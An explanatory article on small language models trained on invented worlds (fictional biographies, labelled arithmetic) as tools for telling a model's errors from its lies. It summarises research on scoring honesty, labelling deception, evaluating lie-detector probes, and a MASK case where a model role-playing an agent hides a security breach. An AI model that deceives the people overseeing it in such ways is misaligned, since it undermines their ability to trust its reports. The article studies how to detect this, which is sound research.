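# Small language models trained from scratch on invented worlds as tests of honesty

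## Why researchers build models whose every fact is known

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. The systems that people use for questions, coding and conversation begin as language models trained on enormous collections of web pages, books and other writing. Some researchers instead invent a small world, write a program that generates text about it, and train a small model only on that text. The world may consist of a hundred thousand fictitious people with birthplaces and employers, of arithmetic problems, or of moves in a board game. The text is called a controlled corpus because the researchers wrote the program that generated it and can therefore list every fact and error in it, and how often each occurs.

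The resulting models have almost no practical use. Researchers build them to study honesty, specifically whether a model that outputs something false had learned the correct fact, which is very hard to determine in larger systems.

### An error and a lie

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, including Anya Briar Forger, born in Princeton, New Jersey. Suppose a model trained on her biography answers "Chicago" when asked where she was born. Perhaps it never learned her birthplace, because her biography appeared only once in training, and it answered "Chicago" because many people in that world were born there. Or perhaps it did learn Princeton, and would say so in other circumstances, but still answered "Chicago." The same answer is an error in the first case and may be a lie in the second.

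Errors need no motive to explain them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model fitted to a body of text should be expected to generate some falsehoods even if the text contains none. Their proof compares two tasks, producing valid statements and sorting valid statements from plausible errors, and shows that the first is at least as hard as the second:

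err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors among the model's outputs, and err_iiv is the share of statements that would be misclassified if the same model's probabilities were used to judge validity. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is normally small after training. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, and each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives, so |V|/|E| is tiny and nobody can tell right from wrong for birthdays that the training text left out. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Counting a model's false statements therefore does not measure how often it lies.

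*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 test cases to score honesty and accuracy separately. It measures honesty by comparing what a model states with what it believes, and accuracy by comparing what it believes with the facts. It defines lying as making a statement S that differs from one's belief "with the intent of causing a receiver to believe S is true". This definition rightly counts a model as lying if it has wrongly learned "Chicago" and outputs "Princeton" in order to mislead, even though "Princeton" is the true answer. A falsehood, by contrast, is any statement that contradicts the invented world, whatever the model has learned.

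To apply the definition, Ren and colleagues first give the model a prompt that pressures it to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They then ask about the same matter neutrally three times and add two indirect yes-or-no questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. Inconsistent answers are classed as "no belief", and the model's statement can't then be scored as a lie. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, the amount of computation spent on training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models' individual scores are now dated, but the correlations show that a test that only checked facts would have overstated the larger models' honesty.

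### Why a pretrained model's beliefs are hard to label

All of this depends on B. For a pretrained model, meaning one trained on large natural corpora whose facts nobody has fully listed, the two obvious ways to find out what B is are to search its training data or to prompt it with questions.

Researchers mostly can't look up whether a language model's training data contained a given fact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they disclose. The average was below 41 points out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque topics. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but only a high-level one. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that OpenAI's summary names broad categories such as publicly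 available internet sources and licensed datasets. Categories that broad can't show whether the data included a particular person's birthplace.

Publishing a model's full training text would not be enough to show which facts it contains. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training text of its OLMo 2 models, which for the largest is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches all of it in seconds for passages matching a model's output word for word. They warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The absence of a match shows even less, because a fact can appear in any wording. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace might appear in a web corpus in French or broken English, where no filter would catch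 it. The nearest thing to an inventory of natural text is *LMEnt* (2025), an index of 400 million mentions of some seven million people, places and other entities in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. Researchers can use it to find the passages that mention Lincoln, but someone would still have to write down what each passage asserts.

Asking a model whether it lied relies on the honesty that is being tested. If the model is maintaining a lie, it will presumably do so in its answers to follow-up questions too. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) explain in *Did you lie?* that the problem is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection. Experimenters can therefore build test cases only from lies that they can detect in some setting. Ren and colleagues checked their labels by asking GPT-4o, in a follow-up that removed the pressure,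 whether it had just lied, and its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. This is some reassurance, but the check still relies on the model's word and covers only the lies that a model will admit once the pressure is off.

### What a labelled example of deception requires

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that testing a deception detector requires cases already known to be deceptive or honest, and that the field does not have them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. To label a transcript this way, an experimenter has to establish that the output contradicts what the model believes, that the model holds this belief in the context where it produced the output, and that it produced the output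 because of the effect on the hearer. The transcript alone cannot establish these conditions, because its words could be the same even if one of them were false.

Misleading behaviour can fail to count as deception because it is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing to go out, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. To find out, we would have to see what the dog does when its owner clearly doesn't believe it. Similarly, a model fine-tuned (given further training) to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice is probably producing a trained response, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, experimenters must vary the situation, especially what the hearer seems to believe, and see whether the behaviour changes in response.

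Role-play can also make it hard to judge whether a model is being dishonest. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but also described the agent's ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as a short story would. MASK's procedure labels the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, any more than a novelist is.

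The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim. With the MASK characters, a single line telling the model to stop role-playing was almost always enough. They conclude that the Qwen instruction changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere. They also considered whether Gemini was just following its instructions stubbornly, but report that "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Even if the question remains unsettled, an experimenter who cannot rule out sincerity cannot reliably label the statement a lie.

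Smith and colleagues think it could be useful to look only for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but this still requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers can try to plant a belief by fine-tuning a pretrained model on documents that all assert some invented fact. They must then check whether the belief took hold, using the same methods that were in doubt to begin with, and earlier work that Smith and colleagues cite found that planted beliefs do not always take hold, especially when the fact is implausible. It is generally hard to infer beliefs from behaviour. We can do it with an animal because we have a fair idea of what it wants, but we are also unsure what a language model wants, and in conversation its only actions are more sentences.

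None of this proves that deception detectors fail. It means that nobody is yet in a position to show that they work.

### What a controlled corpus supplies

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that truth in natural text is hard to separate from style, topic and frequency. An invented world removes part of this difficulty. The program that generates their text assigns every subject x exactly one correct attribute, g(x). If x is Anya Briar Forger and the attribute is a birthplace, then g(x) is Princeton, and a sentence that pairs her with any other city is false. The program can insert falsehoods at any rate the experimenter chooses and record each one. Researchers then train the model from scratch, starting with random weights. A pretrained model taught invented facts would still carry everything it absorbed from text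 whose contents nobody has listed.

The function g is a table of facts and contains no motives or beliefs. To conclude from it that a model is lying, researchers must also ask whether the fact was in the training text, whether the model learned it, and whether the model asserts it. Much confusion comes from treating the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) traced wrong answers from pretrained models back to training corpora and sorted them by whether the corpus contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. When models named the wrong universities for US senators, the corpus often contained the right ones. This doesn't show whether the models had learned the right universities and failed to produce them, or had never learned them. Each appearance of a fact in training, called an exposure, gives the model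 a chance to learn it but doesn't guarantee that it will. In a controlled corpus, the experimenter can count exposures exactly.

At each position in a training text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. If the biographies in the training text place Anya Briar Forger in Chicago, predicting Chicago lowers the loss, whether or not the biographies are true.

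Loss can also measure what a model knows. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss on only the tokens that state a person's attributes, and compares it with the lowest loss a model could reach if it knew how common each attribute was but nothing about individuals. With 200 equally common birthplaces, each a single token, that baseline is ln 200, or about 5.3. A model that gives the right city a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Any average below the baseline requires information about particular people, and the model must have stored that information, because no attribute in this invented world can be worked out from the others. The paper also tests each person's facts in sentence patterns that never occurred with that person in training, which rules out recitation. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a model that completes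 "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town, yet cannot answer when asked which city he was born in. A fact counts as extractable knowledge only if the model can state it when asked in a form that it did not see with that fact in training.

For the third question, researchers can read the model's output, but they have to look inside the network to find a mismatch, such as "Chicago" in the output and Princeton somewhere in the network. As text passes through a model's layers, the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The small models that Ravfogel and colleagues train use 256 numbers per token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as true or false depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on sentences whose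 truth the generating program has recorded, then test the probe on other sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues make half of these sentences true and half false, so a probe that always answered "true" would be right only half the time.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason, because it picks up whatever separates the two groups of examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on pretrained models and found that many tracked how likely a sentence was, or whether it complied with an instruction, instead of whether it was true. In an invented world, the experimenter can at least make such properties vary independently of truth. Even a probe that does track truth shows only that the information is present in the network, which may never use it.

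Researchers can address that last doubt by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. For example, they might shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with true statements and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to Princeton. Zucchet and colleagues intervened in a related way during training. They replaced a new model's attention patterns (the weights with which each position in a text draws on earlier ones) with patterns from a model that had already learned the biographies. This eliminated the long early stretch in which models normally learn nothing about individuals. Just observing the attention patterns change as learning began would not have shown which caused the other.

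## Which facts a model trained on invented biographies can state

Anya Briar Forger comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's bioS corpus, which other researchers have reused and adapted. The corpus lets an experimenter test separately whether a model's weights contain a fact and whether the model can state it when asked. The two results differ far more often than one would expect.

### The corpus and the test

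For each of 100,000 people, the program draws a name and five attributes: a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. It makes these draws independently, so a person's degree gives no clue to where they were born. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the city of their employer's headquarters.

The program then writes one sentence per attribute, choosing each from about 50 templates. For Anya's birthplace it writes "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ", and another person might "owe their roots to" a city. In the basic version, each person has one biography of about 73 tokens. The sentences always follow the same order, starting with the birth date, and only the first sentence includes the person's full name.

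Fifteen variants present the same facts differently. They give each person two or five biographies with newly chosen templates, shuffle the sentences, replace pronouns with the person's full name, or combine these changes. In a companion corpus called bioR, the language model Llama writes the biographies in freer prose. All of a person's biographies agree with each other, whereas *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) gives half of its 2,000 people a second biography that contradicts the first.

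Allen-Zhu and Li test a model with six questions about each person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and accept only exact answers. A model trained only on biographies has never been shown a question, so they also train it on questions and answers about half of the people. They then score it on the other half, the held-out people, whose biographies were in the training text without any questions about them, so the model can answer correctly only by drawing on the biographies.

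In mixed training, the model sees everyone's biographies from the start, along with questions about half the people. In two-stage training, it learns the biographies first and is then fine-tuned on those questions. Two-stage training is closer to how companies build assistants, which are trained on a huge body of text before they learn to answer questions about it.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-type model with 124 million parameters on the basic corpus for about 540 passes. By the end, it predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on the questions about the first half of the people, and it learned those answers almost perfectly. Its mean accuracy on the held-out people was 9.7%.

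Even 9.7% overstates how many of the facts the model learned. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, the only attribute that always comes straight after the name. A model that answered "New York" to every question about where someone works would be right 13.7% of the time, because so many of the employers are headquartered there.

A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better, so model size and training length don't explain the failure. Fine-tuning hadn't simply overwritten the biographies either, since accuracy rose only slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li froze the original weights and trained a small correction on top of them. Changing the biographies did help.

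| Biographies per person in two-stage training | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The model had the same facts to learn in every row. Shuffling a single biography made the results worse, presumably because the birth date was no longer always next to the name. Shuffling five copies helped more than rewording them, and doing both helped far more than either alone.

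Mixed training reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. Four-fifths of the training text was questions and answers, and the model first learned facts about the people in those questions. It later connected these facts with the biographies, and it could answer questions about the held-out people only after that. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies past exam papers before opening the textbook. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compares the two orders in fine-tuning and also finds that mixed training does better. It scored over 38 points higher on held-out questions, although both models had stored the biographies and learned the practice questions.

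In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) found that biographies and questions about the same facts competed for capacity in small models trained on both. These models did worse than models given entirely separate vocabularies for the two formats, which forces a model to treat them as two languages. So we can't assume that a model stores a fact once and uses it everywhere.

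### Where the model keeps the fact

To find out why the single-biography model fails, Allen-Zhu and Li fed it biographies and trained probes on its activations just before each attribute. Each probe had to predict an attribute that might still be several sentences away. Accuracy for the employer stayed at around 2%, roughly the level of guessing, while the model read Anya's name, birth date, birth city, university and major. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% immediately before the words "Meta Platforms".

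The model had therefore learned the employer, but could state it only after the preceding details. Allen-Zhu and Li think it was inferring the employer from those details, as if anyone with that birth date and that university must work for Meta. In a corpus with a fixed order, this rule works well because few other people share those details, so training does not replace it. A question supplies only a name, without the details the rule requires.

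With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probes were almost perfect from the first position, before the model had read any attribute. Shuffling explains this, because if Anya's employer may come first, last or in between, only her name reliably precedes it.

Another probe received only the person's name. Across variants of the corpus, its accuracy rose and fell with that of the model's answers. This suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to state facts already linked to the name, but can do little about other facts. The evidence is correlational, since Allen-Zhu and Li did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. The probes are also only nearly linear, because training them could slightly adjust the model's word embeddings. A failed probe shows that a simple classifier cannot read the fact when the model is given the name alone. The fact may still be in the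 weights, because the same model can complete the biography.

One experiment added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people kept their single shuffled biography, and Allen-Zhu and Li took the fine-tuning questions only from the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people still rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the probes found their attributes attached more directly to their names. Training on the celebrities' biographies had apparently led the model to link facts more directly to names, including those of the original people. The celebrities' text had to resemble the others' to have this effect, and adding Wikipedia and books did not produce it.

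Whether a model can state Anya's birthplace depends partly on what the corpus contains about other people. Someone with a list of the training text may therefore know exactly how often her birthplace appeared, and in which words, and still be unable to tell whether the model can state it.

### Questions that need more than recall

In a second paper, Allen-Zhu and Li gave models that could already state these facts a slightly harder task. Most of these models had been trained on the corpus with five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, and could give the correct birth date almost every time and the correct major 98% of the time.

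A model could give Anya's full birth date as "October 2, 1996" but fail when asked for only the year. The biographies always put the month and day before the year, and the model apparently had to state them first to get the year right. Similarly, when the biographies always named the employer before the city of work, a model could answer "Which company and where?" but did much worse on "Where and which company?"

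Other questions required one step of reasoning, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. Although there are only twelve months to sort, the models were right just 75.9% of the time after 10,000 training examples, where guessing would give 50%. They reached 94.2% when they wrote out the month first. Comparing two people's majors on an arbitrary scale of "luckiness" was even harder to do directly. After training on 50,000 people, the models were right 53.9% of the time when they answered directly, hardly better than guessing, and 99.6% of the time when they wrote down both majors first. Practice at writing out the facts did little to improve their direct answers.

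The models failed most clearly at searching backwards, from attributes to a person. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models all six of a person's attributes and asked for just the first name. Accuracy was close to zero for both training orders and for every variant in which the name came before the attributes. It rose only when they rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the name. A model trained to predict the next token learns to produce "Princeton" after "Anya Briar Forger", but that training doesn't require it to recall Anya's name when given Princeton.

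A test that looks for dishonesty in inconsistent answers could wrongly count these failures as dishonesty. A model can state a birth date correctly and then get the year wrong, and one that can describe Anya in full will fail to name her from the description. The order of words in the training text is enough to explain both failures in these models, though a person who answered this way might well be hiding something.

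### How large a model the corpus needs

A model might also fail because it has no room left. In a third paper, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual information a model can hold, in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among n options takes log₂ n bits. For N people and a model with P parameters, they define the capacity ratio as

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

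Here N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's remaining loss, summed over tokens, on a person's name and on all of that person's attributes. The formula counts all log₂ S₀ bits for a person's attributes if the model predicts every one with certainty (p₂ = 0), and none if it predicts them only from how common each attribute is (e^p₂ = S₀). Even a perfect model cannot predict which person the program will pick next, so the lowest possible p₁ is ln N, which leaves at most log₂(N₀/N) bits per name.

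A birth date in bioS contains about 16 bits of information, because it is one of 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possibilities. The program uses 200 years and only the first 28 days of each month.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |
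| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

There are 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million possible names, so with 100,000 people each name adds log₂(160 million / 100,000), or about 10.6 bits. This brings the total to 58.2 bits per person and about 5.8 million bits for the whole corpus.

When each fact had 1,000 exposures, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. This held for models of 1 million to 500 million parameters and populations of 10,000 to 10 million. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. For 1,000 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li choose a safe model size by dividing the number of bits by 1.8, which gives about 3.2 million parameters for bioS. With 100 exposures, a model would need at least 5.8 million parameters to store the same corpus.

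The model that scored 9.7% had 124 million parameters. Its roughly 540 exposures fall between the two conditions, so it had room for between 20 and 40 times as much information as the corpus contains, and lack of space cannot explain its failure. Models trained on a single fixed biography per person also store close to 2 bits per parameter by this measure, even though questions can extract almost none of those facts. This is because the measure uses the loss on biographies, which these models predict very well.

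Other papers report somewhat different figures. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much random data GPT-style models could memorize and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, bioS would fit into 1.6 million parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly within 40,000 exposures. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, it found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

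Basareh and colleagues dispute that capacity grows in proportion to size when the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, isn't counted. Their largest set needed fewer than 5,000 parameters outside the table. But each person or thing in their data had its own token, so the table grew with the data and made up 99% of the model. The table can't grow this way in bioS, where people share a fixed stock of name tokens, so the result probably doesn't lower the estimate for bioS much.

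*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applies estimates of this kind outside invented worlds. It estimates the size of models from the facts they can state, using a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter as its theoretical basis. Allen-Zhu used bioS again in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) to compare network designs, with 100 exposures and up to 2 million people.

A model can store very different amounts of knowledge from the same number of exposures, depending on the rest of its training text. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text junk and gave each useful fact 100 exposures. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. When they put a special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, the loss shrank to a factor of 2. The model had learned from the text alone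 that passages with this token were worth storing.

### How facts arrive and how they are lost

All these results describe models after training. Zucchet and colleagues tracked how a model with 44 million parameters learned during training, usually from biographies of 64,000 people. They adapted the biographies so that every sentence repeats the person's full name before the attribute, and they never trained the model on the same biography twice. The model learned in three phases.

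The model very quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed at the no-knowledge baseline for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. The loss fell below the baseline as the model began to link particular people to their attributes.

Zucchet and colleagues think the plateau lasts so long because the model has not yet learned to attend to the person's name. When it predicts Anya's birthplace wrongly, training can correct the stored link between Anya and Princeton only if the prediction drew on her name. Early on, the model mostly attends to the words that show what kind of attribute is coming. Attention to the name grows during the plateau. The experiment with borrowed attention patterns supports this account, since it removed the plateau.

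The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, because the model could learn where to look from the frequent ones, but it then learned the rare people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau without this slowdown by starting with a small group and adding everyone else later. They also suggest that a shorter plateau partly explains the benefit of celebrities in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

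The number of times a fact appears in training may be a poor guide to whether the model can state it. In one of the paper's runs, 8,000 of the 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. The paper's settings imply that each of the other 120,000 appeared about eleven times, yet the model got only around half of their attributes right. An experimenter who assumed that the model knew every fact in its training data would have been wrong about half the time for these people.

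The model also began to give confident answers about people who were not in its training text. Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 such people throughout training. During the plateau, it spread its probability over the possible answers according to how common they were. Shortly after the plateau, as it learned about the people it had seen, it started to assign unseen people particular birthplaces and employers.

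A loss above the baseline means that the model is doing worse than if it had used only the general statistics. With 200 equally common birthplaces, a model that gives every city the same probability has a loss of about 5.3, which is the baseline. If a model instead gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong city and divides the rest evenly among the other 199, the correct city gets about 0.0005 and the loss is 7.6.

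The model was less confident on average about unseen people than about those it had learned, so its confidence contains some information about which answers are invented. But an average difference across thousands of people is not enough to classify a single answer reliably. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) uses 2,000 invented people to study how to predict whether the training text contained a fact.

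The model has learned to produce a birthplace when given a name, and it does so for new names too. Its training text contained no examples of declining to answer.

A model can also lose facts it has learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people, its performance on the old ones fell sharply within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The drop was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new text helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop. Some old facts survived even when the average loss had risen almost to the baseline.

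The model's attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, so it still seemed to attend to the right parts of the text. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers, which appear to store the links between names and attributes. In support, they reproduced the main effects in a tiny network without attention, trained to match random keys with values. Further training on people the model had already seen did not cause a comparable collapse. In the run with 128,000 people, it raised accuracy on those who had appeared less often from about 50% to nearly 70%.

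### A failure to retrieve can look like concealment

Suppose the model trained on single biographies answers "Chicago" when asked where Anya was born. The experimenter's records show that the training text gave her birthplace as Princeton hundreds of times, and the model continues with "Princeton" when given the start of her biography. It seems to have the correct answer and to give it in one setting but withhold it in another, as a liar would.

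Yet this model cannot retrieve the stored fact, Princeton, from the name alone, so calling its answer a lie would be a mistake. Ren and colleagues' procedure would avoid that mistake here, because it infers a model's belief from its answers to neutral questions, which would also be wrong or inconsistent. A procedure that inferred the belief from the corpus or the completed biography would record the answer as a lie.

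To argue that a model is concealing a fact, an experimenter would first have to show that it can state the fact when asked the same question in a neutral setting. If it then gives a false answer when, say, the hearer seems easy to fool, failure to retrieve the fact becomes a less likely explanation, though the extra words describing the hearer might themselves disturb retrieval. A sensible control would be to add a passage of similar length that gives no reason to lie. Another would be to let the model write out what it knows about Anya before it answers, since this corrected many of the failures in Allen-Zhu and Li's second paper.

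The experimenter needs to take more care after fine-tuning the model to produce falsehoods. If the fine-tuning text introduced new people, the model may have lost the facts it learned earlier, and it might then answer falsely about Anya because it can no longer state the truth. The experimenter would need to test whether the model can still state facts that the fine-tuning gave it no reason to misstate.

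Very large models can also fail to retrieve facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when questioned in several forms without reasoning first. Backward questions were especially hard, but in multiple-choice tests the models recognized the right answers to them as often as for forward questions.

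## Arithmetic written by truthful and untruthful agents

Every biography of Anya Briar Forger in bioS gives the same birthplace. Natural text is less consistent. One website states a fact correctly and another gets it wrong, and a model trained on both must learn to continue both. It will predict better if it can infer what kind of author wrote the text so far.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions from a single author, and these are the only clue to the author's type. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the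 author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for authors of the first type, it generated that type's propositions 89% of the time, so the network was also using this information to generate text.

Andreas did not designate either set of beliefs as true, so his probe cannot have been detecting truth. He also argues that if a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

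### The persona hypothesis

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) sought to explain how a model trained to imitate contradictory text could separate true statements from false ones. According to their persona hypothesis, the model groups sources that share features. Wikipedia and scientific journals, for example, are both written formally, cite evidence and are usually right. A model that has grouped them into one persona can treat Wikipedia as reliable on a topic that only the journals covered in the training text.

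The myth that blood type shapes personality gives Joshi and colleagues an example of a model doing more than repeating whichever claim it saw most often. A model asked "What personality does someone with type A blood have?" may repeat the myth, but it answers correctly when asked "Do people with blood type A have certain common traits?" The myth is equally common in the training text either way. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the first question sounds like it comes from someone who believes the myth, and that the model continues as such a person would.

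### One equation with two meanings

To test the hypothesis where they controlled the sources, Joshi and colleagues generated arithmetic. Their corpus consists of equations, each labelled with the agent who wrote it. The program picks an agent a, an operator op and two whole numbers x and y, all at random, and then computes the answer z:

z = opᵀ(x, y) with probability p(a, op), and otherwise z = opᶠ(x, y)

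Here opᵀ is the operator's true meaning and opᶠ is its false one. An agent who is truthful on an operator uses the true meaning with probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful agent does so with probability between 0 and 0.2. The program never sets the probability to exactly 0 or 1, because real sources are rarely that consistent.

In the first experiment, the two meanings of an operator are x + y + r₁ and x + y + r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are numbers below 70 that the program draws separately for each operator. Suppose it draws 12 and 45. The true answer to "23 op 41" is then 23 + 41 + 12 = 76, and the false answer is 23 + 41 + 45 = 109. If agent A is truthful with probability 0.9, the program writes

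A | 23 op 41 = 76

nine times out of ten, and ends the line with 109 otherwise. The answer 109 is a coherent error, meaning that it follows from one consistent false rule, so a model can learn to compute it just as it learns to compute 76. Joshi and colleagues describe the untruthful agents as having false beliefs about what the operators mean. On that description, the corpus contains a great many falsehoods and no lies.

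The model is a transformer with four layers, four attention heads per layer and 128 numbers per token. Each agent, operator and digit has its own token. The model trains on 70% of the equations and is tested on the other 30%. Unlike a birthplace in bioS, the answer to an unseen equation follows from rules that the model can learn.

Training rewards the model for using the agent's name. If two agents use the true meaning with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1, a model that ignores the name does best by giving 76 and 109 equal probability, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the name can reach 0.33.

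Joshi and colleagues built two corpora, each with four agents and 8 to 20 operators. In the first, agents A and B are truthful on every operator and C and D on none, so a model could form a truthful persona from A and B. In the second, each agent is truthful on a different quarter of the operators, so no two agents are alike. With 20 operators, a model trained on the first corpus needs to learn only whether each of the four agents is truthful, whereas a model trained on the second must learn this for each of the 80 combinations of agent and operator.

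### Predicting whether an answer will be true

The probe in this experiment uses the activations at the equals sign, before the model has produced any digit of its answer, to predict whether that answer will be the true one. Joshi and colleagues trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. If they had used the same operators for both, the probe could have succeeded by memorizing that A is truthful on the first operator, D is untruthful on the second, and so on. To succeed on new operators, it has to use information that holds across operators.

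For every number of operators, the probe had a higher F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) when the corpus contained a truthful persona. Without that persona, the probe's scores varied widely between runs. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a probe can distinguish true from false only if the truthful agents form a cluster.

A probe that detected only the agent's name would produce the same pattern. In the first corpus, agents A and B answer truthfully whatever the operator, and the same four agents appear in training and testing, so holding out half the operators doesn't stop the probe from relying on names. In the second corpus, each agent is truthful on two of the eight operators, so names are a poor guide and can mislead. For example, if both operators on which A is truthful fall in the training half, A answers truthfully on half of the training operators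 and none of the test operators. That could account for the erratic scores.

The comparison also has smaller weaknesses. F1 scores depend on how common each class is, and half of the agent–operator pairs are truthful in the first corpus but only a quarter in the second. Joshi and colleagues also report results for the layer that scored best on the test set, over only three runs. Neither problem seems likely to explain the whole difference, though the agent's name could.

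It is also unclear what "true" adds in this experiment. The program draws r₁ and r₂ from the same range, and two agents use each. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would give the same kind of corpus. The model had no way to learn which pair of agents the experimenters considered truthful, so at most it learned that there were two pairs.

### New agents on an operator they never used

A second experiment tests the hypothesis more directly, using seven agents and four operators. A and B are truthful on all four operators, and C is untruthful on all four. The training text includes equations by D, E, F and G for the first three operators only. D is untruthful on all three, E is truthful on one, F on two and G on all three. Joshi and colleagues then test the model's predictions on equations in which these last four agents use the fourth operator.

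The test uses new operators, designed so that their true and false meanings would be unrelated but about equally hard to learn. One operator's true meaning is the first digit of x + 4 plus the first digit of y + y. Its false meaning is the last digit of y + y plus the first two digits of x. For x = 23 and y = 41, the true answer is 2 + 8 = 10 and the false answer is 2 + 23 = 25.

The model gave the true answer for G and the false answer for D fairly consistently over four runs. In effect, it predicted that an agent who had agreed with A and B so far would continue to do so, and that one who had agreed with C would keep agreeing with C. The results varied more for E and F, whose records were mixed. In a comparison corpus, A, B and C were each truthful on only two of the four operators, so there was no consistently truthful agent for G to resemble. The probability of the true answer then ranged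 from almost 0 in some runs to almost 1 in others.

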